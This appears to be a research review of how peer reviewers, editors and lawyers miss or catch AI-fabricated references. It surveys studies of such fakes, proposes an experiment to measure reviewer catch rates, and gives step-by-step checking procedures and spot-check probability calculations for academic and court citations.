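Fatigue may also affect how well reviewers check long reference lists. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to judge whether news items were legitimate or fake and whether a person or a machine had written them. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items, then declined after about 30, when participants increasingly called everything fake. If reference checking worked the same way, a tired reviewer would wrongly flag more genuine references towards the end of a long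 list.

However, the evidence for the fatigue finding is weak. Loth and colleagues report 2,318 judgements in total, or about 2.2 per person, which is inconsistent with their report that everyone judged at least five pieces and that the median was 12. If the total is correct, at most 77 people can have judged 30 pieces or more. In addition, the participants judged the text itself, whereas looking up one reference after another may tire people in a different way.

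None of these tests gave an expert an invented reference with both permission and instructions to look it up.

| Test | Experts? | Invented references? | What participants had to do | Looking things up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Pick the AI-written manuscript | Not allowed |
| Li and Aral | No | Yes | Rate their trust in an answer | No rule reported |
| Godlee | Yes | None reported | Review a paper | No rule reported |
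| Schroter and colleagues | Yes | None reported | Review a paper | Some reviewers did |
| Shcherbiak and colleagues | Yes | No | Rate quality and the chance of AI authorship | No rule reported |
| Nahar and colleagues | No | No | Rate the accuracy of an answer | No rule reported |
| Loth and colleagues | No | No | Judge news as real or fake | No rule reported |

### Spotting a fake by reading, and finding it by checking

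An expert can catch a fake citation by noticing that something in it looks wrong, such as an unfamiliar paper by a well-known colleague, or by looking up a citation they did not suspect and finding that no such work exists.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes software trained to separate fabricated from genuine references using only features of the entry itself. Given one of each at random, the software would rate the fabricated one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time, or 83.4% if the references came from a model it hadn't seen in training. The strongest clue was that fabricated entries list fewer authors, an average of 1.81 compared with 2.07 for genuine ones. A person looking at a single entry could hardly use a difference that small, but software can combine many of them.

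People may do better when they have knowledge that the software lacks. Sakai and colleagues think that only reviewers whose expertise is close to the cited work are likely to notice a fake by reading, and that reviewers can almost never notice one outside their field in the time available. This is a judgement from their audit, and no experiment has tested it. The veterinary test supports it only slightly. Seven specialists recognised the AI abstract on the familiar topic and four did on each of the other topics, but the difference shrank to one person after they had seen the introductions and references.

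Looking references up should work much better, but it can still require judgment, and experts who do it don't always agree. In the hypospadias study, two reviewers independently classified the chatbots' citations as verifiable, partly verifiable, fabricated, too general to look up, or missing. They agreed on 80.9% of 157 records before they settled their differences. Some of the disagreements may have been about how to label a vague or partly wrong entry rather than whether the source existed.

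In the *BMJ* experiment, a few reviewers searched the literature without being told to and found that the test papers came from published articles. Schroter and colleagues write that some of them then assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had deliberately corrupted them and looked harder for errors. A reviewer who searches for a chimeric reference and finds a similar real paper could likewise assume that the reference is genuine.

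We can combine the two routes in a simple formula:

catch rate = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

Here *s* is the share of fakes that the reviewer looks up, *d* is the share of those that the reviewer recognises as fake, and *r* is the share of the remaining fakes that the reviewer flags from reading alone. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer looks up 10% of the fakes, recognises 95% of those, and flags 5% of the rest from reading. The reviewer would catch 14% of the fakes overall, but would catch 95% by looking up every reference. Reviewers could therefore have a low catch rate in ordinary review even if they recognise almost all the fakes they look up.

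Research on other reviewing tasks gives mixed evidence on whether instructing reviewers to check would be enough to close that gap. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers, after training and with an online tool based on a standard reporting checklist, identified missing information in reports of randomised trials more accurately than journals' usual review process did. But Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on such lists probably have little or no effect on how complete the published reports are. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of 22 randomised trials, found little evidence that training or checklists improve reviewers' reports or the final papers, though it judged the evidence scarce.

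Checking that a source exists is a narrower task than any of these and requires less judgement. Instructions could therefore work better for references than for reporting standards, provided reviewers follow them.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give experts a realistic document with some fabricated references and many genuine ones, and ask them to report problems entry by entry. Two existing collections could supply some of the material. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) contains 2,526 labelled entries covering 14 types of hallucination, and *CiteAudit* (2026) contains both real citations and deliberately altered ones. For *CiteAudit*, a model with web search gathered evidence on each entry, and the researchers then checked it by hand. Both collections were built to test software, so researchers would still need to place the entries in a document where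 a specialist would expect to see them.

The seeded references should be of several kinds, because a single catch rate would hide large differences between them.

| Kind of reference | What a reader might notice | What a search would show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented title and authors | An unfamiliar paper in a familiar field | No such work |
| Real title, invented authors | The wrong names on a known paper | A matching title, but different authors |
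| Real author, invented title | A paper the author isn't known to have written | The author's other work, but not this paper |
| Real work with a wrong year | Very little | The right work with a different date |
| Genuine but obscure work | An unfamiliar paper | Possibly nothing in the main indexes |

Flagging the obscure but genuine work as fabricated is a false alarm, and without such entries the test would make overly suspicious reviewers look good. The work with the wrong year is real but cited inaccurately, so the researchers would have to decide in advance how to score a reviewer who flags it. This choice can change the results. When Kim and colleagues rescored entries of this kind, a different software checker came first.

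The test should also vary the review conditions. A simple design has four groups, in which reviewers either may or may not look up references and either are or aren't warned about fabricated ones. Results from the groups barred from lookup would show what people notice by reading. Comparing the two groups allowed to look up references would show how much a warning helps when reviewers can act on it. A fifth group, told to look up every reference, would show the best reviewers can do. Barring lookup probably requires a supervised session, since researchers can't enforce a ban on people working at home.

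If reviewers are allowed to look up references, the researchers should record which ones each reviewer searched for, because a reviewer who never looked up a fake needs different help from one who looked it up and accepted a similar paper as a match. The researchers should also ask reviewers afterwards whether they noticed anything that they left out of their reports.

Reviewers who know they are being tested may behave differently, but testing them without warning raises ethical problems. Leopold's experiment used a compromise. The journals told their reviewers that a test manuscript might arrive in the following year and let them opt out, then sent it without further notice. In a test of how well reviewers check references, the advance notice shouldn't mention references.

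Putting more fakes in each document makes the estimated catch rate more precise but the test less realistic. With 60 reviewers in a group and five fakes per document, the researchers would have 300 chances to observe a catch. If the true catch rate were 30%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, or somewhat more because results from the same reviewer tend to be similar. With one fake per document, the margin would be about 12 points. But five fakes in one list is unusual in published papers, and a reviewer who finds one will probably start looking for others. The researchers could give some reviewers one fake, some five and some none, and compare the results.

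Four groups of 60 would need 240 completed reviews. At the 53% response rate in Godlee's trial, that means inviting about 450 people, close to the number invited for that trial in the 1990s.

Such a test would yield a catch rate and a false alarm rate that people could apply elsewhere. Its precision would not apply to published papers, because they contain a far smaller share of fakes than the test documents would.

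## Why do experts overlook invented references?

Experts seem to overlook invented references mainly because they rarely look them up. Most fakes look real, and a paper seldom has more than one or two, so a reviewer who skims the list is unlikely to notice them. Citations also make the public trust an answer more, even when they are irrelevant or invented, but there is much less evidence that they affect experts this way.

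### Reviewers rarely look references up

For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about how they handle references. They advertised the survey on social media and emailed 300 people from the programme committees and author lists of leading conferences. Of the 97 people who replied, they excluded three who claimed both to check every detail of their references and to paste in entries unchecked. Only 30 of the remaining 94 answered the questions for reviewers.

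| Question | Answers from 30 reviewers |
|---|---|
| Do you check the reference section? | Carefully 7, skimming 18, no 5 |
| Have you clicked on a DOI to verify that a cited paper exists? | Frequently 2, occasionally 13, rarely 9, never 6 |
| Have you ever suspected that a submission contained fake references? | Yes 6, no 24 |

Of the 30 reviewers, 23 (76.7%) did not check references thoroughly. With so few answers, the true share among similar reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. When asked what they look for in a reference list, 28 reviewers chose missing related work and only 10 chose whether the cited papers exist.

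People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures may be worse. Among respondents who use AI tools, 86.7% said they always verify references from an AI model, even ones that look perfect. Yet 41.5% of all respondents admitted pasting references from the internet without checking them. Xu and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that some respondents gave the answer they thought they should.

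Errors in published papers also suggest that few people check references. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cite a well-known paper on the AugMix method under the wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the error to a faulty "cite" button on a website. Anyone who searched for that title could have found the mismatch. The error got through review in all 16 papers, though some reviewers may have noticed it and thought it too minor to mention.

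Some editors find many fake references when they check for them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then checks them by hand. She told Naddaf and Quill (2026, *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*) that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. She did not make these checks before 2025. This is one month at one journal, and others may receive far fewer fakes, but an editor could find them with ordinary tools.

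Reviewers may not check references because they think it is someone else's job. In the survey, 86 of the 94 respondents (91.5%) held authors primarily responsible for verifying references, and only three named reviewers. In a commentary on the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara also call on authors to take responsibility for the whole manuscript, including its references, CIDRAP reports. Holding authors responsible is reasonable, but if they skip the check, nobody else has a clear duty to do it.

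### Fakes that look right

Naddaf and Quill examine one reference that an AI model invented in a 2025 study. It cites an article on single-session interventions for mental health, by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article doesn't exist, but each part of the reference would pass a quick check. Schleider has published on such interventions, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, the page range is plausible for the volume, and the DOI begins like those of the journal's real articles.

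To study how fake citations get through review, Ansari sorted the 100 that GPTZero found in NeurIPS 2025 papers into five categories. Ansari gave each one a main category for its most obvious fault and a second for another fault.

| Category | Main fault | Second fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: every part is invented | 66 | 1 | An article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
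| Partial attribute corruption: real and false details are mixed | 27 | 3 | A real paper on a reasoning test called MuSR, with two authors missing, one added, and the wrong conference and year |
| Identifier hijacking: the identifier belongs to a different paper | 4 | 29 | A paper on "few-shot learning with EFL" whose arXiv number leads to a paper with another title and other authors |
| Placeholder: the entry is visibly unfinished | 2 | 4 | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
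| Semantic hallucination: the title suits the field but no such work exists | 1 | 63 | A paper on the inner workings of GPT-2, attributed to "Nanda, N.", probably Neel Nanda, who does study such things |

Ansari reports that all 100 fakes combined several faults, and argues that this is why reviewers miss them. But Ansari assigned two categories to every fake, which guaranteed that result. The categories also overlap. A wholly invented reference has an invented title, so it also counts as a semantic hallucination if the title sounds right, and 50 of the 66 wholly invented references had that combination. Nobody else classified the fakes independently, so we don't know whether another person would have sorted them the same way.

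The categories are more useful as a list of shortcuts that can mislead a reviewer. A false reference can have a title that suits the field, familiar names and a working link. In 33 of the 100 fakes, the identifier was valid but belonged to another paper. A reviewer who clicked on one would have seen a real paper and might not have compared its title with the entry.

However, the sample contains only fakes that got past reviewers. Plausible appearance explains their success only if the fakes that reviewers caught looked less plausible. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups, and the few known cases don't fit the theory well. Reviewers caught the "Jane Doe" references in the ICLR submission "BrainMIND", but NeurIPS reviewers missed an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and another by "Firstname Lastname". Anyone who read these references would see that they look wrong, so the reviewers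 most likely didn't read them.

The supposed author of a convincing fake is one of the few people who can recognise it by reading. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, received an alert that a dental journal had cited his work. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the entry listed *Nature* as the journal, and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped find references and that the authors had "independently reviewed and verified" them all. The journal corrected the entry after Cabanac reported it. Peer reviewers seldom see references attributed to themselves, so they can't count on recognising fakes this way.

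### One or two among dozens

Fabricated references are also rare in finished papers. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* gives totals from the *Lancet* audit that work out to about one fake in every 24,000 references. Rates are higher in computer science, but an affected paper there still usually has only one or two fakes. If one of a paper's 40 references is fake, a reviewer who looks up four at random has a one in ten chance of picking it.

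Reviewers also get little practice at spotting fake references because they are rare. Suppose 3% of submissions contain one, in line with the shares that conference organisers have reported. Someone who had reviewed ten submissions would have a 74% chance of never having received an affected one, and after 20 submissions the chance would still be 54%. The 24 reviewers in the survey who had never suspected a fake may have missed some or never been sent any. Xu and colleagues don't report how many papers each person had reviewed.

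Some papers full of fakes still got past reviewers, which suggests that rarity isn't the main problem. One of the NeurIPS papers had 13 fabricated references. The Columbia team found 18 fakes among the 30 references in the surgical paper, and those fakes matched the topic and named real experts in the field. The lawyers in *Noland* also missed 21 false quotations in a single brief. We don't know how many similar documents reviewers stopped, but these three show that a document full of fakes can pass if nobody looks any of them up.

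The rarity of fabricated references matters less for people who grade raw model output. A single answer may contain several, which would give the grader a good chance of finding one after only a few lookups.

### Citations make answers more convincing

A list of references may discourage checking by making a text look well researched. The best evidence comes from experiments with the public. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. The citations were relevant web links for some groups and links taken at random from other people's questions for others.

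Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with no citations. Participants could hover over a link to see its address, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%).

Looking at random citations seemed to cancel their benefit. Participants who looked at them rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But participants chose which citations to look at, so those who looked may have been more doubtful to begin with. Hovering over a citation also shows only the page's address, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens when people open the page and read it.

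Li and Aral found that invalid references raise trust as much as valid ones, and that references had a larger effect on less educated participants. Academic reviewers might therefore be less susceptible, but we can't tell from a difference within the general public how much smaller the effect would be for specialists.

*Search Arena* (2025) analysed the votes of people who chose between two answers from AI models with web search. An answer was more likely to win if it had more citations that supported its claims (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference.

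Researchers seem to be more discerning. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected researchers' votes on AI answers to scientific questions. The number of citations barely affected the votes, but answers did better when their citations supported them and worse when the citations were irrelevant.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and 169 from ResearchQA, a smaller collection whose judges had doctorates or were studying for them. It estimated how a difference between two answers changed the chance of winning, after allowing for length and content. Each figure is for a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers typically differ.

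| Difference between the answers | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citations spread more evenly over more sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

These experts did not simply reward a longer list. But the results are correlations, and neither collection tested whether experts can recognise an invented source. SciArena gives its models real papers to cite, so fabricated references should be rare there. A reader can see the mismatches in ResearchQA, such as a citation number with no entry in the list, without opening any source. Hou and colleagues also caution that experts can be lazy when judging citation quality.

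The judges in both collections could open the cited sources but may not have done so. No experiment here compares experts who opened the links with experts who didn't, so it is unclear how much the mere presence of citations makes expert reviewers less careful.

### An author who did check

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care and led the *Lancet* audit, had earlier used an AI chat tool to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that such tools invent sources, so he checked every citation, he told 林 (2026) in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor queried one reference, a fake that the tool had inserted without Topaz noticing. The fake had also passed several layers of peer review, according to CBS News.

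Neither account explains why his checks didn't catch the fake reference. He may have missed it, or the tool may have added it while polishing the text after he had checked the list. In the second case, even a perfect check would have failed. An author who asks a model to improve the wording may not expect it to change the references, and so may not check them again.

A reference check can also be too weak to catch an invented source. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* describes a paper that cited an article its supposed author never wrote. Mohammad Abdollahi, the journal's editor-in-chief, said that two of the paper's authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. A model that can invent a reference may also wrongly confirm that one exists, unless it searches for the work and someone reads what it finds.

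### Signs that justify a lookup

Some fakes have visible warning signs. Xu and colleagues found a fake reference in a NeurIPS 2025 paper that credits "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, which combines common names with a generic journal title. However, real researchers can have common names too. A reference without generic names may also be fake, because chimeric references often borrow the names of well-known experts.

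Fewer authors than usual and a recent date are weaker signs of fabrication. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the genuine references averaged 11.7 years old and those labelled as hallucinated averaged 10.5. "Et al." appeared in 22% of the genuine references and 5% of the hallucinated ones. If 20% of a model's references are fabricated, one without "et al." still has only about a 23% chance of being fabricated, because most genuine references lack it too.

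Software can combine many such signs. The classifier described earlier uses 27 features of a reference's text, such as title length and number of authors. Its AUC (area under the curve) is 0.876, which means it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine reference 87.6% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the best single feature, the reference's age, reached only 0.619.

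The software's score depends on which model generated the references. When its training data included no references from a given model, its AUC on that model's references ranged from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. Reviewers usually don't know which model an author used, if any.

An AUC of 0.876 doesn't mean that 87.6% of flags are correct. Before the software can flag anything, someone has to decide how high a score counts as suspicious. Suppose they choose a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of genuine references. If the scores of fakes and genuine references both follow bell curves of the same width, the software would catch about half of the fakes. The results for 10,000 references would be:

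| | Finished human work, 0.14% fabricated | Raw model output, 20% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 14 | 2,000 |
| Fakes flagged | 7 | 1,000 |
| Genuine references flagged | 499 | 400 |
| Precision | 1% | 71% |

With so many false alarms, a flag alone would not justify accusing an author. Looking up the flagged entries first would still make sense, since a lookup takes little effort and can settle most cases.

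The software's real performance could be worse. It was trained on references that models wrote, so its performance on lists that people compiled is unknown. It was also trained on the study's strict labels, and most of the references they marked as "hallucinated" were probably real works. The software may therefore partly detect inaccurate entries instead of invented ones.

A reviewer who looks up only the entries that seem odd would also miss the most convincing fakes. The reference to the invented Schleider article cites three real authors and a respected journal, and nothing in its text would give a reviewer a reason to look it up.

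## How should a reviewer check a reference list, and how many entries must be checked?

A reviewer can usually establish whether a source exists by following its identifier, comparing the title and authors with the record, and searching for the title if anything is missing or doesn't match. To be fairly sure of catching a single fake among 40 references, the reviewer has to check nearly all of them. A random sample of five would include that fake only 12.5% of the time. If 12 of the 40 were fabricated, a sample of five would include at least one fake 85% of the time.

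### Checking one reference

These steps run roughly from the quickest to the slowest. If everything matches at step 2, the reviewer can go straight to step 6.

1. Open the identifier, if the entry has one, and see which record it leads to.
2. Compare the title, authors, venue and year with that record.
3. If the identifier is missing, dead or leads elsewhere, search for the exact title in at least two indexes that cover the field. Then search for the authors' names with a few words from the title.
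4. Look in the contents list of the journal issue or conference proceedings, and see what is on the cited pages.
5. Write down the result as "confirmed", "exists, with errors", "not found" or "not checked". Keep "does not exist" for cases with positive evidence.
6. Open the source and find the passage that supports the claim.

Kim and colleagues sort the fake citations in their *HALLMARK* collection by how much work it takes to expose them. The easiest have a DOI that doesn't resolve or a venue that doesn't exist. Others have a valid DOI but list authors who don't match its record. The hardest have a title very close to a real paper's, or are plausible throughout, and a checker has to consult several sources to rule them out.

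A dead or wrong identifier is weak evidence of fabrication. İlter found 41 real works with faulty identifiers, and 30 of those identifiers led to a different work. Two others had codes that the publisher ACM displays as DOIs but has never registered, so they do not resolve. A link can also fail because of a network problem. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of chatbot answers about orthodontics, recorded a DOI as absent only when both the DOI resolver and Crossref, a registry of scholarly DOIs, returned a definite "not found". The researchers first tested this procedure on five DOIs they knew to be real. A reviewer can likewise test one known DOI before concluding that the reference is wrong.

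Checking a reference's authors against the published record exposes many fakes with plausible titles. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes software that flagged 94 of the 100 fakes on GPTZero's NeurIPS list, overwhelmingly because the authors didn't match. But this works only if the checker has found the right record. İlter's software also compared authors, yet it flagged only two of the nine chimeric references this way. In five of the others, it couldn't find the real work from the altered title. A person who searches for the name of the method instead of the full title may still find that work.

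The best indexes to search depend on the subject and language. The checkers in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* searched PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and then CNKI, an index of Chinese research. A second index helps because each has gaps and can list a work that doesn't exist. Information Today reports that medical librarians have discussed searching Google Scholar for the exact title, but warns that the manuscript's author may have taken a fake reference from there. The reviewer should therefore look for the paper itself or its page on the publisher's site.

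A reviewer who finds the full text of a cited work online can still be misled. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked 353 papers from four supercomputing conferences held in 2025. One paper cited a work that was not in the publication named in the entry. A text with the exact title was on ResearchGate, a website where anyone can upload a paper, but it had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline.

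Reviewers can use the contents list to settle cases that searches leave open. Xu and colleagues found a reference to "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from the 2021 proceedings of OSDI, a conference on operating systems. They couldn't find the paper in Google Scholar or the computer science index DBLP, but either could have missed it, so they went through the complete proceedings and confirmed that it wasn't there. Bienz and colleagues also check the cited location. If they find a similar paper there by the listed authors, someone has probably rephrased its title. If the location doesn't exist or holds an unrelated paper, and a web search finds nothing similar, they treat the reference as untraceable.

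Reviewers shouldn't report a failed search as proof of fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations* counts a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches find no matching publication and the entry contains demonstrably false details. An incomplete entry doesn't count if its remaining details are correct and identify a real work. Naddaf and Quill's description of how *Nature*'s news team checked suspicious references includes a separate outcome, "unable to check", for cases the team couldn't settle using the journal's archives.

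The last step matters even when the reference is genuine. *How Are Citations Wrong?* cites an earlier manual estimate that 25.4% of citations misreport their source, with major errors in 11.9% of citations. A source may study different patients, measure a different outcome or reach a weaker conclusion than the citing sentence claims. Abstracts often leave out these details, so the reviewer should find the relevant passage in the full text and note its page.

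### Why a working link proves little

The reviewer has to go beyond the first step because an entry can have a correct arXiv number but invented authors, as the Self-Refine entry in İlter's audit did.

| Check | Result | What this result alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Open the arXiv number | A real paper about Self-Refine | The reference is genuine |
| Compare the titles | Similar, but the entry adds "with GPT-4" | The paper has a new title, or someone made a slip |
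| Compare the authors | The real authors are Madaan and colleagues, and the entry lists other people | The entry is badly wrong or describes another paper |
| Search for the entry's title and authors together | No matching paper | The work described does not exist |

A reviewer who only clicked on the link would accept the reference. Software that only tests whether identifiers work would do the same.

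The difference in titles could be innocent, because authors sometimes rename a preprint when they revise it. The arXiv page shows the latest title first, so the reviewer should also open the earlier versions. For this reason, İlter's software compared each entry with both the first and the latest title.

The final search rules out the possibility that the survey cites a real paper by other researchers about using Self-Refine with GPT-4 but gives the wrong arXiv number. Without that search, the reviewer could mistake such an error for a fabricated citation.

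A reference with the wrong authors isn't always fabricated, either. Another entry in the audit has the correct arXiv number for a paper by Jing and Rahman on faults in power grids, but a different title and author initials. İlter counted this as a metadata error because the entry still points to an identifiable work. A third entry credits a *Nature* feature on generative AI to "Jo, A.", although Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden wrote it. The name resembles that of the illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so the mistake probably came from software that took names from the credits.

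Since researchers draw this line differently, a reviewer's report should describe the mismatch. For the Self-Refine entry, the reviewer could write that the arXiv number leads to a paper by Madaan and colleagues, that its title and authors differ from those in the entry, and that a search found no paper matching the entry. The editor can then ask the authors for an explanation without first deciding what to call the fault.

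### Genuine works that look fake

Most references that fail an automatic search are real. Of the 2,530 entries that Xu and colleagues' software could not match, 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites, code or other non-academic sources. İlter manually reviewed 326 doubtful entries and found that 189 were real works listed either as cited or under a later title, 79 were items such as blog posts, technical reports and theses, and only 13 were fabricated.

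| Genuine work | Why a search may fail | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Article with a translated title | The index has only the original title or doesn't cover the journal | The authors' names, the original language and a regional index |
| Renamed preprint | The main record shows a newer title | Earlier versions of the preprint |
| Thesis | Many indexes leave theses out | The university's repository |
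| Technical or government report | It may have no DOI or index record | The issuing organisation's website |
| Very recent paper | Indexes haven't added it yet | The journal's or conference's own website |
| Work with a shortened or garbled title | The wording no longer matches | The authors' names with one or two keywords |

Real works that are missing from standard indexes can easily outnumber fabricated ones. Janse van Rensburg (2025), in *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, used an AI agent to check 1,212 references from 24 published papers. About 8% were affected by a lack of access to non-English databases, and 5% were reports, theses or similar works without standard indexing. The audit found only three to five fabricated references, or at most 0.4%. A reviewer who treated every unindexed work as fake would mostly accuse honest authors, especially those who cite research in languages other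 than English.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, had a similar experience when he informally tested two academic search tools. Software flagged 7 of 100 references as especially suspicious, but all seven were real. The causes of these false alarms included missing DOIs, different titles for different versions, and a dropped word that turned "Cite Unseen" into "Unseen".

Some cases stay unresolved after a careful search. *Nature*'s news team checked the 100 most suspicious publications that an AI tool had picked from more than 4,000. The team confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, found that the suspicious references in 22 were genuine, and couldn't decide on the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in other languages. In such cases the reviewer can ask the author for a copy of the source, which an honest author who has read it should usually be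 able to provide.

### Checking a court case

The legal equivalent of a DOI is the citation that gives a ruling's location in the law reports. In "576 U.S. 644", 576 is the volume, "U.S." is the series of law reports and 644 is the first page. If a reviewer enters that citation in the Free Law Project's *citation lookup*, part of the free database CourtListener, the tool returns *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

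The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* recommends searching for the case name alone and for the citation without the names. If both searches lead to the same ruling, the case exists. If they lead to different rulings, the reviewer should compare the court and date to see which part is wrong. If neither search finds anything, the reviewer can check the cited page in the printed volume or ask the clerk of the court that supposedly issued the ruling.

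Searching separately for a case's name and its citation is useful because a mismatch can mean either that the citation is wrong or that the name is invented. One brief in a US appeal cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as "216 F.3d 659". The case is real, but the volume should have been 276, and a search for the name would have found it. In other filings, the name is invented and the citation belongs to an unrelated ruling. UNC Law Library says that the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked such a name to the real case at that location. As with the Self-Refine entry, a reader could follow the link, see a real document and wrongly accept the citation.

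Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, divide faulty case citations into five kinds. A database lookup is enough to detect the first two, but detecting the other three requires the text of the ruling.

| Fault | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Search for the name and the citation |
| The name and citation belong to different cases | Compare the results of the two searches |
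| The cited page does not support the point | Open a copy with the official page numbers |
| The quotation is not exact | Search the ruling for the quoted words |
| The ruling does not support the legal argument | Read the relevant part of the ruling |

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that a citation can have several of these faults at once, so the reviewer shouldn't stop after correcting the name. Checking the text can be hard without a subscription. Liu and colleagues note that many US rulings are behind paywalls and that free copies often lack the official page numbers.

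A professional database is much better evidence than a general web search, but it can still be wrong. After Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* ruling to his decision in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis both carried its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days and added warnings. Anyone who read the decision it was attached to would have seen that the ruling was fake.

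English lawyers can look up many rulings for free in official sources. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) lists the government's legislation database, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Keystone Law's *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI* quotes the judges as adding that the barrister could have searched the National Archives website or visited the law library at her Inn of Court, her professional body.

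### The chance that a spot check finds a fake

Suppose a document has *N* references, *d* of which are fabricated, and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random. The spot check misses every fake only if all *n* come from the *N* − *d* genuine references. The number of ways to choose *n* items from *N* is written C(*N*, *n*), so

chance of including at least one fake = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

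If one of *N* references is fake, a random check of *n* references has an *n*/*N* chance of including it. Checking 5 of 40 references therefore gives a 12.5% chance. With two fakes among the 40, the chance of missing both is (35/40) × (34/39), or 76.3%, so the chance of including at least one is 23.7%.

| Fakes among 40 references | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 20 | Checks needed for at least a 95% chance |
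|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 38 |
| 2 | 23.7% | 44.2% | 75.6% | 31 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 78.3% | 97.6% | 18 |
| 12 | 85.1% | 98.5% | Over 99.9% | 8 |

Spot checks are therefore good at exposing documents full of fakes, but they usually miss a single fake. Xu and colleagues found that 89% of the papers with invalid references had only one.

The length of the list matters much less when the share of fakes is high. If 60 of 200 references were fabricated, five random checks would include at least one fake 84% of the time, almost the same as if 12 of 40 were fabricated. But if only one of the 200 were fabricated, five checks would find it only 2.5% of the time.

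Clean checks lower the chance that a list contains fakes much more when bad lists contain many of them. Suppose 3% of submissions contain one fake among 40 references and the rest contain none. Five clean checks would lower the chance that a submission contains a fake only from 3% to 2.6%. Now suppose 30% of AI-written reports contain 12 fakes among 40 references and the rest contain none. Five clean checks would lower the chance that a report contains fakes from 30% to 6%.

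A reviewer with limited time can start with five or ten random references and check the whole list if any of them is fabricated. Fabricated references cluster, so finding one makes others more likely. Several metadata errors may also justify a full check. Two surveys contained most of the fabricated references that İlter found. One of them also had the most metadata errors in the audit, and the other had the most entries that only partly matched a real work.

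### When the check itself fails

The formula assumes that a reviewer recognises every fake they look up. If they recognise only a share *q*, the chance of catching a single fake falls to *q* × *n*/*N*. If there are several fakes and the sample includes *k* of them, the reviewer misses all *k* with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, assuming the mistakes are independent. Averaging this over the possible values of *k* gives the overall chance of missing every fake in the list.

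The next table compares a perfect check with one that catches 90% of fakes and one that catches 67%. The 90% is an invented figure for a careful reviewer. The 67% is the most a reviewer who only tested links could have caught on GPTZero's NeurIPS list, because Ansari found that 33 of the fakes used another paper's identifier, which would pass a link test.

| Fakes among 40 references | Check 5, recognise all | Check 5, recognise 90% | Check 5, recognise 67% | Check all 40, recognise 90% | Check all 40, recognise 67% |
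|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 11.3% | 8.4% | 90% | 67% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 21.5% | 16.2% | 99% | 89% |
| 12 | 85.1% | 81.0% | 68.7% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A reviewer who recognises 90% of fakes can't have a 95% chance of finding a single fake, even by checking the whole list. A reviewer who only tests links would miss a single fake a third of the time, even after opening every link. But in a small spot check, the sample size usually limits the result more than the quality of the checks. With a sample of five, going from 67% to perfect recognition raises the chance of finding a single fake from 8.4% to 12.5%, whereas doubling the sample to ten doubles the chance.

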